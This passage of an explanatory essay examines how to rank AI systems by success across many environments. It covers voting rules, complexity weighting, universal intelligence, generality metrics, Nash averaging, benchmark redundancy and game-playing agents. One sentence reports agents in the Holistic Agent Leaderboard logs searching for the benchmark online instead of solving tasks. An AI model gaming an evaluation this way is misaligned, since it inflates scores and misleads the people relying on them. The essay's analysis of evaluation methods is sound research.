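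*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) applies this idea to environments voting on which of two agents is more intelligent. Letting one voter decide would mean judging intelligence by a single environment. Alexander argues against this for environments and agents that involve no chance. A second agent could replay the actions that a clever agent takes in the environment, ignoring everything it observes. Both would earn the same reward, so by this test they would be equally intelligent. The same argument works against judging agency by one environment, since the replaying agent isn't responding to anything.

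Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, which here are the environments. Alexander used a later result to show that with infinitely many environments, some rules satisfy the conditions without one environment determining the ranking. But the proof doesn't show how to construct such a rule, so nobody can use one to rank actual systems.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, checking whether the rankings fit a pattern that rules out cycles, such as single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can line up the systems so that each voter ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. The invented example fits if we put B between C and A. C ranks first in the smallest games, A in chess, and B in checkers and Go. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on HELM MMLU, and the pattern held for all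 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. It is therefore common enough to be worth checking for, but evaluators can't assume it.

### Weighting environments by complexity

So far, every game has counted equally. Anyone who thinks that playing chess well is a greater achievement than playing tic-tac-toe well will want chess to count for more. A weighted sum does this by multiplying the score in each environment by a weight that represents how much that environment matters, then adding up the results.

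Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the five games have complexities of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, in the order of the table. We could make each game's weight proportional to its complexity, so that chess counts 3.5 times as much as tic-tac-toe. Or we could halve the weight for each extra unit of complexity, so that a game of complexity c has a weight of 2 to the power of −c and tic-tac-toe counts 32 times as much as chess.

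| Weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain mean) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.46 | B, C, A |
| Proportional to complexity | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.268 | B, A, C |
| 2 to the power of −complexity | 0.008 | 0.376 | 0.382 | C, B, A |

The weights in the last row don't add up to 1, so its figures are comparable only with one another. The chess specialist scores slightly higher than the small-games player when complex games count for more, but the small-games player scores slightly higher than even the generalist when simple games count for more. The generalist is far better at checkers, chess and Go, but with these weights that counts for less than the small-games player's advantage of 0.1 at the two simplest games.

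The range of environments in which a system succeeds and the complexity of those environments are different quantities. C has a wider range than A at a threshold of 0.8, but A succeeds in a more complex environment. To combine range and complexity into one number, we have to decide how many simple environments count as much as one complex one. Shavit and colleagues' environmental complexity covers both quantities but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other, so we can't use it to determine whether A or C is more agentic, even if we know all their scores and agree about how complex each game is.

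### Universal intelligence

It may seem perverse to give simple environments more weight, but the best-known formal measure of performance across environments does exactly that. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals in a "wide range of environments". They then turn each part of the definition into a term in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

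Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The "wide range of environments" is E, the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Computable environments may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, and it represents the agent's ability to achieve goals. The limit on total reward keeps the sum finite, even if the interaction goes on forever. With this limit, Legg and Hutter also don't have to choose how much to discount future rewards. They didn't want to fix how far ahead an agent should look, because looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

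K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. The choice of machine can affect the ranking. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long, irregular string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

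There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they want the measure to reward using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward this too. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

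A complex environment can be easy to succeed in. Legg and Hutter describe one that has an intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can succeed there by doing nothing. They suggest that a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. The difference between complexity and difficulty matters for accounts of agency that give credit for success in complex environments, because a system shouldn't get credit for complexity that has no bearing on its goal.

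Planning does raise an agent's score under the formula in environments where it leads to more reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can either rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns more than five times as much as it would have by resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that the agent that looks ahead will generally have higher universal intelligence.

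Legg and Hutter call Υ a measure of intelligence, not of agency, although it is about achieving goals through action. Υ has no term for supervision. They allow the agent to be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, so a program and a person who approves its every move can count as one agent, with the same score as the program alone.

The formula also might not rank the board-game program above the chess program. The board-game program dominates on a list of board games, but Υ covers every computable environment, including vast numbers unrelated to board games. Legg and Hutter note that chess has very little weight. Slight differences in how the two programs behave in some very simple environments could affect their scores more than forty extra board games.

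### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, mainly because it depends on K. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, one would have to run every program shorter than the best one known and see whether any produces the string. Some of those programs may never stop, and no general method can determine which ones. One can therefore find a short program for the string but can't always rule out a shorter one. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and the rewards in each may continue forever. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the measure "mathematically unwieldy" for these reasons and instead compares agents by a form of voting among environments.

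Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found a practical way to avoid calculating K. They generated random programs one symbol at a time, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the average needs no explicit weights. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

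They wrote the environments in an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Because some programs might never stop, they limited each one to 1,000 computation steps per turn and discarded any that exceeded the limit. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring reward in which situations, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate possible futures. It approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence but could not run on any computer.

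With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents' scores rose in that order, from Random to MC-AIXI. With fewer turns, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, though the others stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness suggest that its more complex model takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends on how long the agents have to learn. The original formula doesn't require choosing a duration because it puts no time limit on interaction.

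Legg and Veness also varied how many futures MC-AIXI simulated before each action. On their test, more simulation consistently raised its score for success across environments. This is some evidence that such a score can increase with planning, a trait associated with agency, although it comes from a single agent designed to plan.

The order of the six agents is weaker evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. Legg and Veness expected this order, and they acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They did show that one can approximate the formula and get sensible results for simple learning programs.

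### Separating capability from generality

All these methods reward a system both for performing well and for doing so across a wide range of environments. Measuring breadth separately would help show whether it is related to agency.

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why low variation in a system's scores is a poor measure of its generality. Suppose one system scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second system's scores have four times the variance, but only because they are twice as large. If each task is simply pass or fail, the variance depends entirely on the proportion of passes, so it adds no information about generality. Hernández-Orallo also notes that if generality means similar success across tasks, a system that does terribly at everything is completely general.

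*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes taking difficulty into account. It gives the example of two systems that take the same six four-question tests and have the same average score of 0.625. The first gets some questions right on every test, while the second fails two tests completely, so the first looks more general if judged by variance. The paper counts the second as more general because it is consistently good at easy questions and its failures are on hard ones, whereas the first always fails questions from one particular domain, however easy they are.

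Their measure starts with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. They use it to define four quantities:

- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The moment, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, is larger when more of the system's successes are at high difficulties.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is Γ = 1/S.

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, its curve is a single step. Then 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Solving hard tasks while failing easier ones increases the spread and lowers generality.

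Three more invented systems attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none above it. Its capability is 3, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The second solves 60% of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is 6, twice the first system's, but its spread is 4.9 and its generality only 0.20. The third solves every task above difficulty 7 and none below. Its capability is 3, the same as the first system's, but its spread is 6.5 and its generality 0.15.

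A weak system can therefore be completely general in this sense, as long as it fails only at difficult tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can do a wide range of things, but only simple ones. They also found the opposite combination in a test where people and programs completed series of letters. A program called repdiff, which relies on arithmetic progressions, solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones that followed other patterns. It had higher capability than one of the human participants, but lower generality.

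They also defined a normalised version of generality, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare results across tests with different scales of difficulty. A system whose success is unrelated to difficulty scores about 0, and one that succeeds only on the hardest tasks scores −1. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, their average normalised generality was 0.31, and its correlation with capability was 0.03. Among 48 people who completed letter series, the correlation was 0.36. Capability and generality can therefore be nearly independent, but how independent they are depends on the test.

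This kind of generality can rank systems differently from breadth. To apply the measure to A, B and C, suppose that each game's difficulty equals its complexity, and that a system's score in a game applies to all difficulties between the previous game's and that game's. B has the highest capability, 7.2, compared with 3.6 for C and 2 for A. But C has the highest generality, 0.78, compared with 0.42 for B and 0.22 for A. B succeeds in more games than C at a threshold of 0.8, but it falls short by the same amount at every difficulty, whereas C is perfect at the easy games and does badly at the hard ones. If more general systems are more agentic, then whether B or C is more agentic depends on which kind of generality is meant.

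The results also depend on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. They first measured a flower's difficulty by how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to a different species, and then by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify it. A type of decision tree was the most general program by the first measure, but a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, was the most general by the second.

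If two systems are completely general in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense, the more capable one solves every task that the less capable one solves. Set inclusion can then rank them without any weights, as it can for the board-game program and the chess program. Ranking real systems involves difficult choices because they, like the chess specialist, fail at some easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones.

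## How much does the ranking depend on which environments are chosen?

Unless one system does at least as well as the other in every environment, someone who chooses the environments and their weights can put either system first. How much this matters in practice depends on how much reasonable people would disagree about which environments to include.

### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment, but it still requires a choice about how to weight them. The weights depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the shortest description of each environment.

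Switching to another universal machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for a string a billion bits long, but in the formula a ten-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

In the earlier example of three systems and five games, weighting each game by 2 to the power of −complexity ranked the systems C, B, A. If we instead measure complexity on a machine with chess built in, a one-bit program might describe chess while every other game takes five more bits than before. The chess specialist (A) would then score 0.50, the generalist (B) 0.46 and the small-games player (C) 0.06, which reverses the order.

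Leike and Hutter proved that the formula can be manipulated this way in general. The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence only if the measure uses the same machine that AIXI uses to weight possible environments. For example, suppose an environment gives no reward after the first action AIXI would choose, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the measure uses a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum.

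Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would rule such machines out. They describe how Müller (2010) looked for a stable way to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. We could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard.

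An evaluator can still choose one reference machine and publish it, as Legg and Veness did with their extended version of BF. This makes scores reproducible, but it doesn't make the weights right. It would be more informative to repeat the test with several languages and trust only the comparisons that hold in all of them. The result would often be a partial order, which seems to reflect what we know fairly.

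### Should simple environments count for more?

Even people who agreed on a machine might not agree that simple environments deserve more weight. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but reject Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. They object that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They infer from science that the simple and the complex exist side by side, as when elementary particles combine to form galaxies. They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, for example to limit computation, but point out that this doesn't require the truth to be simple.

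This objection depends on reading the weights as probabilities. Legg and Hutter also wanted the weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor. But if simple environments aren't especially common, it is less clear why a measure of success in the world should reward using it so heavily.

If the weights on an infinite list of environments have a finite total, a finite number of environments must receive nearly all of it, so some favouritism is unavoidable. Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore applies to favouring simple environments in particular, and a critic would still need to say which environments to favour instead. In Dominitz and Manski's own framework, decision theory, a decision-maker first discards dominated options. They concede that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the rest.

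We can give every environment on a finite list the same weight, but this isn't neutral, because the result depends on how we divide the world into environments.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose someone adds 23 copies of tic-tac-toe to the five games, changing only the colour of the board, and each system scores the same on the copies as on the original. The small-games player's mean rises from 0.46 to 0.904, just above the generalist's 0.900. Neither system has changed, and the small-games player is still poor at checkers, chess and Go.

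The outcome of a majority vote is even easier to change here. The generalist originally beats the small-games player by three games to two, so adding two copies of tic-tac-toe is enough to reverse the result.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* where adding a single near-copy swaps first and last place. The table shows their scores, with the agents renamed X, Y and Z. The last column uses Nash averaging, their proposed remedy, and is the same with or without the near-copy.

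| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Mean without copy | Mean with copy | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players:

1. Put the scores in all environments on a common scale, if they aren't on one already.
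2. Let one player choose a mixture of agents, aiming for a high score, while the opponent chooses a mixture of environments, aiming to keep that score low.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average score, using the opponent's mixture as the weights.

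In the example, the opponent puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. X and Z are each weak on one of these tasks, so shifting weight towards either task would help one of them. The near-copy of task 3 gets no weight because it gives the opponent nothing beyond what task 3 provides. An exact copy would share task 3's weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that evaluators can therefore include every available task without worrying about redundancy. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) similarly argues that methods of this kind avoid the need for curation.

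This protection is only partial. In the five-game example, the generalist scores 0.9 at everything, so the opponent can't push the best available score below 0.9, and many mixtures of games hold it there. The tie-break in step 3 selects equal weights, which makes the Nash averages identical to the plain means. Under Nash averaging, copies of tic-tac-toe can bring the small-games player level with the generalist but never above it. Copies can still change the order of the other two systems, though. If we add two exact copies of chess, equal weighting gives chess three sevenths of the total, and the chess specialist overtakes the small-games player by 0.43 to 0.36. Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that copies make no difference, but their proof shows only that the equilibria with and without copies correspond, not that the tie-break picks corresponding ones.

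### What Nash averaging throws away

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers took this as a sign that programs had seemed better than humans because the suite contained too many games that suited programs. That may be right, but the tie is weak evidence of equal ability, because all agents that receive any weight at equilibrium must have the same Nash average. The method therefore produces a tie at the top whenever it gives weight to more than one agent.

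Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found a more serious problem when they ran Nash averaging on eight programs and 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. When they added a human and an agent that played at random, the method again gave weight to only four games. Only *Breakout* was in both sets, and the winners changed too.

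The same thing happened with AgentBench, a test of language models in eight environments. GPT-4 came first in seven of them. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, web shopping, and the rest on household tasks, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5. This is a strange result if we want to know how broad a system's abilities are, since the other six environments got no weight.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting. On the Atari data, all nine voting rules they tried ranked the same program, Rainbow, first. Some of these rules also prevent copied agents from changing the result. But Lanctot and colleagues deliberately don't protect against copied environments, because a method that ignores copies prevents evaluators from giving an important environment more weight by repeating it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that a user may have good reason to disagree with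 the weights their method chooses.

So an evaluator can set the weights by hand and risk counting the same skill many times, or let an algorithm set them and risk ignoring skills that matter. I don't think either paper shows how to avoid both risks.

### How much do real benchmarks repeat one another?

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight language models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor explained most of the variation in scores. They also picked benchmarks one at a time to see how many were needed to predict the rest. After twelve, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the systems in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

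Tasks within a benchmark also overlapped in what they measured. Across 52 benchmarks, rankings based on three well-chosen tasks from each had an average correlation of about 0.92 with the full benchmark's ranking. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks test similar abilities, and 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

*BenchScope* (2026) found something similar for language models without harnesses. On a leaderboard of 4,576 models, six benchmarks provided only about 1.7 benchmarks' worth of independent information.

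If benchmarks rank systems in nearly the same order, the choice of benchmarks matters less. The ranking of these language models is therefore probably more robust than one would expect from the invented examples. But success on 54 benchmarks is much weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because many of the successes provide the same information.

These correlations depend on which systems were tested as well as on the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, all from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If we added a chess engine, benchmarks that had looked interchangeable might turn out to test different things. In Lanctot and colleagues' Atari results, by contrast, the eight programs ranked in a different order on each of the 54 games.

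One remedy is to drop benchmarks whose results can be predicted well from the others. Shi and colleagues found that FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialised abilities, were hard to predict from the rest, while some very difficult benchmarks were easy to predict. Difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether a new environment adds information. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that averaging over redundant benchmarks gives too much weight to the abilities they all measure, but says that a redundant benchmark can be worth keeping to represent a shared ability.

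*Active Evaluation of General Agents* tests another approach, in which an algorithm decides which environment to sample next. When the rankings in individual environments differed strongly from the true ranking, choosing environments so that different orderings were represented proportionally reduced errors faster. The researchers could measure these errors because they had generated the data from a known ranking, but real systems may have no true ranking.

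A smaller set of tasks can also reproduce the full set's ranking when that ranking is flawed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that using 15 tasks per benchmark gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated saving of 82%. The paper notes that this shows only that the smaller test preserves the ranking, not that the ranking is valid.

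Choosing environments by difficulty can introduce a bias of its own. Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from the larger pool, includes only tasks on which three leading models together succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later took the finished test alongside models that had played no part in the selection. It was probably at a disadvantage, because some of its failures during selection would have been bad luck, and the selection kept tasks partly because it had failed them. (Shi and colleagues did repair or remove many faulty tasks afterwards, so the effect may be small.)

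### Mean, median or worst game

Two evaluators can agree on the list of environments and still disagree about how much a system's weakest results should count. For example, scores on the Arcade Learning Environment's 57 Atari games are commonly scaled so that random play is 0 and a human benchmark is 1. The scale has no upper limit, so a program can score many times the human level in one game and close to 0 in another.

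Here are three invented systems on that scale. The interquartile mean is the average after dropping the 14 lowest and 14 highest scores.

| System | Scores in the 57 games | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 in 6 games, 0.5 in 51 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 2 in 40 games, 0 in 17 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| F | 1.1 in every game | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

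D has the highest mean although it is worse than the human in 51 games. E learns nothing in 17 games but still has the highest median, because a system can score 0 in 28 of the 57 games without affecting its median. The interquartile mean reduces the influence of extreme scores, but it still ignores a system's 14 worst games. F ranks first only when systems are compared by their worst-game score.

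A claim about breadth depends most on the games where a system does worst. DeepMind claimed that Agent57, its 2020 program, beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. A single failure would have refuted that claim, however high the other scores were.

But the worst score is also the statistic that depends most on which games are chosen. If we add one game that no system can play, every system's worst score is 0 and they all tie. A system that fails at one game also gets the same worst score as a system that fails at all of them.

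Another drawback of judging systems by whether they beat a human is that it can't separate systems that all do. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found this on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems unrelated to Atari. The contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when judged by whether they beat the median human. Dong and colleagues argue that raising the threshold only moves the problem, and recommend graded credit based on the logarithm of the ratio between a system's result and a reference result. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 times the reference counts as much as going from 25 to 50 times. That would greatly reduce D's advantage from its six best games. Someone who cares mainly about failures could still reasonably choose another scale.

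Publishing each system's count at every threshold, as with the five games, would avoid relying on a single statistic. But it wouldn't show which system is better overall when one leads at low thresholds and the other at high ones.

### Familiar environments

None of these remedies accounts for whether a system, or its developers, had already seen the environments. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out environments should differ from those available during development. In 2024 they surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and sorted them by the level of generality the designers seemed to intend.

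| What the agent is supposed to handle | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task in fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task in changing conditions | Booking flights after the website changes | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Browsing the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
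| Tasks in several domains | Browsing the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

This count was lenient because Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to designers who had only said they intended to create a suitable held-out set. Seven of the benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one.

Their main case study is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, succeeded at 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice the rate of the best agent in the original WebArena paper, partly because its developers had written policies for those particular tasks. For example, several tasks required visiting a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, and STeP got there by adding a fixed suffix and the username to the site's address.

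This works until the site changes its addresses. One task may call on dozens of such policies, so even a small chance of failure in each adds up. If each works 98% of the time and a task needs 30 of them, the agent will finish only about 55% of the time. STeP's developers aimed to write reusable policies for known tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But someone reading the leaderboard could easily mistake the score for an ability to use websites in general. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP's accuracy would be drastically lower on unseen websites.

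Success in familiar environments measures coverage, or how many environments a system's training or developers have prepared it for, rather than adaptation, the ability to cope without that preparation. A trained system may have a separate routine for each environment, like the router with its fifty game programs, and counting successes in familiar environments can't distinguish such a system from one with a single general method.

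Adding familiar environments doesn't solve this. A system can score well even on universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment, without working anything out for itself. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, and show that a program can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a table. The table would be impossibly large in practice, and someone would first have to know what AIXI would do.

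Held-out environments are the best remedy, but they are hard to maintain. Developers who see the test can build for it, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend considering whether to keep it secret. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is fair and whether it contains near-duplicates of public environments. How different the held-out environments need to be from the public ones depends on the claim being tested. A new shopping website may be a fair test of whether an agent can shop online, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent could learn to control a robot.

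## What have tests across many environments shown?

An AI that "plays sixty games" could be one system that works out each new game for itself, or sixty systems that each trained at length on a single game. To tell which, we need to know how many environments a test covers, whether the system or its developers had seen them before, whether the same trained system was used in all of them, and how much people helped. The best-known tests differ greatly on these points.

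### Programs that read the rules

The closest real programs to Shavit and colleagues' system that plays any board game come from general game playing, which has had its own competition since 2005. At the start of a match, each program receives the rules of a game in a formal logical language. The rules specify the starting position, the legal moves, when the game ends and how many points each player gets. The program has a fixed time to study the rules and a time limit for each move, and it must play without help. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) contrasts such programs with Deep Blue, whose designers could build in methods that work only for chess.

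The router with fifty specialist programs would lose this competition because none of its programs can play a game with new rules. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, simulated many complete games from the current position and favoured the moves that tended to lead to good results. This method works for any game whose rules the program can read.

Doing better in this competition is therefore evidence of adaptability, but of a limited kind. The rules are complete and correct, so a program can calculate exactly what each move would do and never has to discover how its environment works. The original rule language also covered only finite games without chance or hidden information, which excluded backgammon and poker. Since the programs play one another, the winner may be far from expert at any particular game.

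### One method, or one player?

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a very high level. It starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2018, used the same learning method and network design for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Training took nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go.

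AlphaZero's learning method succeeds in three environments, but each trained network succeeds in only one. The chess network, for example, can't play Go. If the board-game example is about trained systems, AlphaZero is three specialists. We can call AlphaZero broad if we count the method as the system, but then the system also includes the researchers who choose a game and start a new training run.

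MuZero, its successor, played the same three board games and 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) did not give it the rules. MuZero learned to predict what mattered for its decisions, such as the reward, and used those predictions to plan. This removed one kind of human help, but the researchers again trained a separate network for each game. For their main Atari results, they used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A higher score shows greater skill at a familiar game, and a longer list of games shows that the method applies widely, but neither shows that a trained network can play a game it wasn't trained on.

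In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of them, it got over half of an expert's score, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. Gato learned mostly by imitation, and much of its training data came from specialist agents. By default, the researchers also showed it a successful demonstration of the task at the start of each control test.

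Gato is much broader than AlphaZero, but it trained on all 604 of its tasks, so that number measures coverage. The researchers also held out four tasks, then trained Gato on some demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with some of these but not with the Atari game *Boxing*. Success on more familiar tasks would show wider skill, but it wouldn't be much evidence of how quickly Gato learns or how well it would manage without demonstrations.

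### Video games outside the training set

Developers of more recent game-playing systems have put more emphasis on unfamiliar games. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, combines the language model Gemini with training in a range of 3D games. It sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can try a new game without special access to the game's software. DeepMind tested it on two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and MineDojo, a research version of *Minecraft*. It did better than the first SIMA in both, but DeepMind acknowledged that it still struggled with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

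Success in *ASKA* is better evidence of adaptability than success in a training game. It is weaker evidence of independence than of adaptability, because a person usually tells SIMA 2 what to do. How much the system decides for itself depends on the instruction. Even in the same game, "prepare for winter" would leave it much more to work out than "walk to the campfire" does.

NitroGen, a network from researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, was trained on a much broader range of environments, using 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Players in these videos had displayed their controllers on screen, so the network could learn which buttons they pressed in each situation. After some further training on each unseen game, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of a network with the same design and no earlier training. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from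 25% to 38%, for example.

Experience of many games helps NitroGen learn another, which is evidence of faster adaptation. But it reacts to what is on the screen, and its developers acknowledge that it does not plan far ahead or follow instructions in language. It therefore shows little long-term planning, one of the characteristics of agency that Chan and colleagues list, although it trained on more than 300 times as many different games as AlphaZero. NitroGen would rank above AlphaZero by number of environments but below it by how far ahead each system looks.

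### Language-model agents in several domains

Games make it easy to compare systems, but a system that books travel or repairs software is closer to what most people now mean by an agent. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) tests language-model agents on nine benchmarks in web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. According to Lassiter and Bent, it standardises how evaluators run these tests, tracks costs, and analyses the agents' logs for shortcuts that would inflate their scores. The logs include cases of agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

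A model that does well on all nine benchmarks has wider skills than one that does well only at programming. But the benchmarks are mostly public, and their tasks come with instructions. Lassiter and Bent also object that they measure particular abilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the components of agency. That seems right, although a customer service test also measures some of those components, since an agent has to ask for information and act on the reply.

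Newer tests focus on professional work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported results on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the model scored 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But Fable's score covered only 113 of the tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If those nine were harder or easier than average, excluding them affected the gap between Astra and Fable.

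Such scores also may not reflect how consistent a system is. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) cite τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which showed that a system able to complete a task once may be much less reliable over repeated trials. OpenAI reported a stricter figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding facts in spreadsheets and reports: it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, to about 91%, if it occasionally fails any of them. Someone who wants to leave the system to work alone needs to know which kind of failure to expect.

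### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt to test how a system copes with unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, a research organisation co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. Its two predecessors were static puzzles in which a system saw a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and had to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

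Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. The player isn't told what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The easy first level acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides what the games demand into four abilities:

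- Exploration: the player has to act in order to get information.
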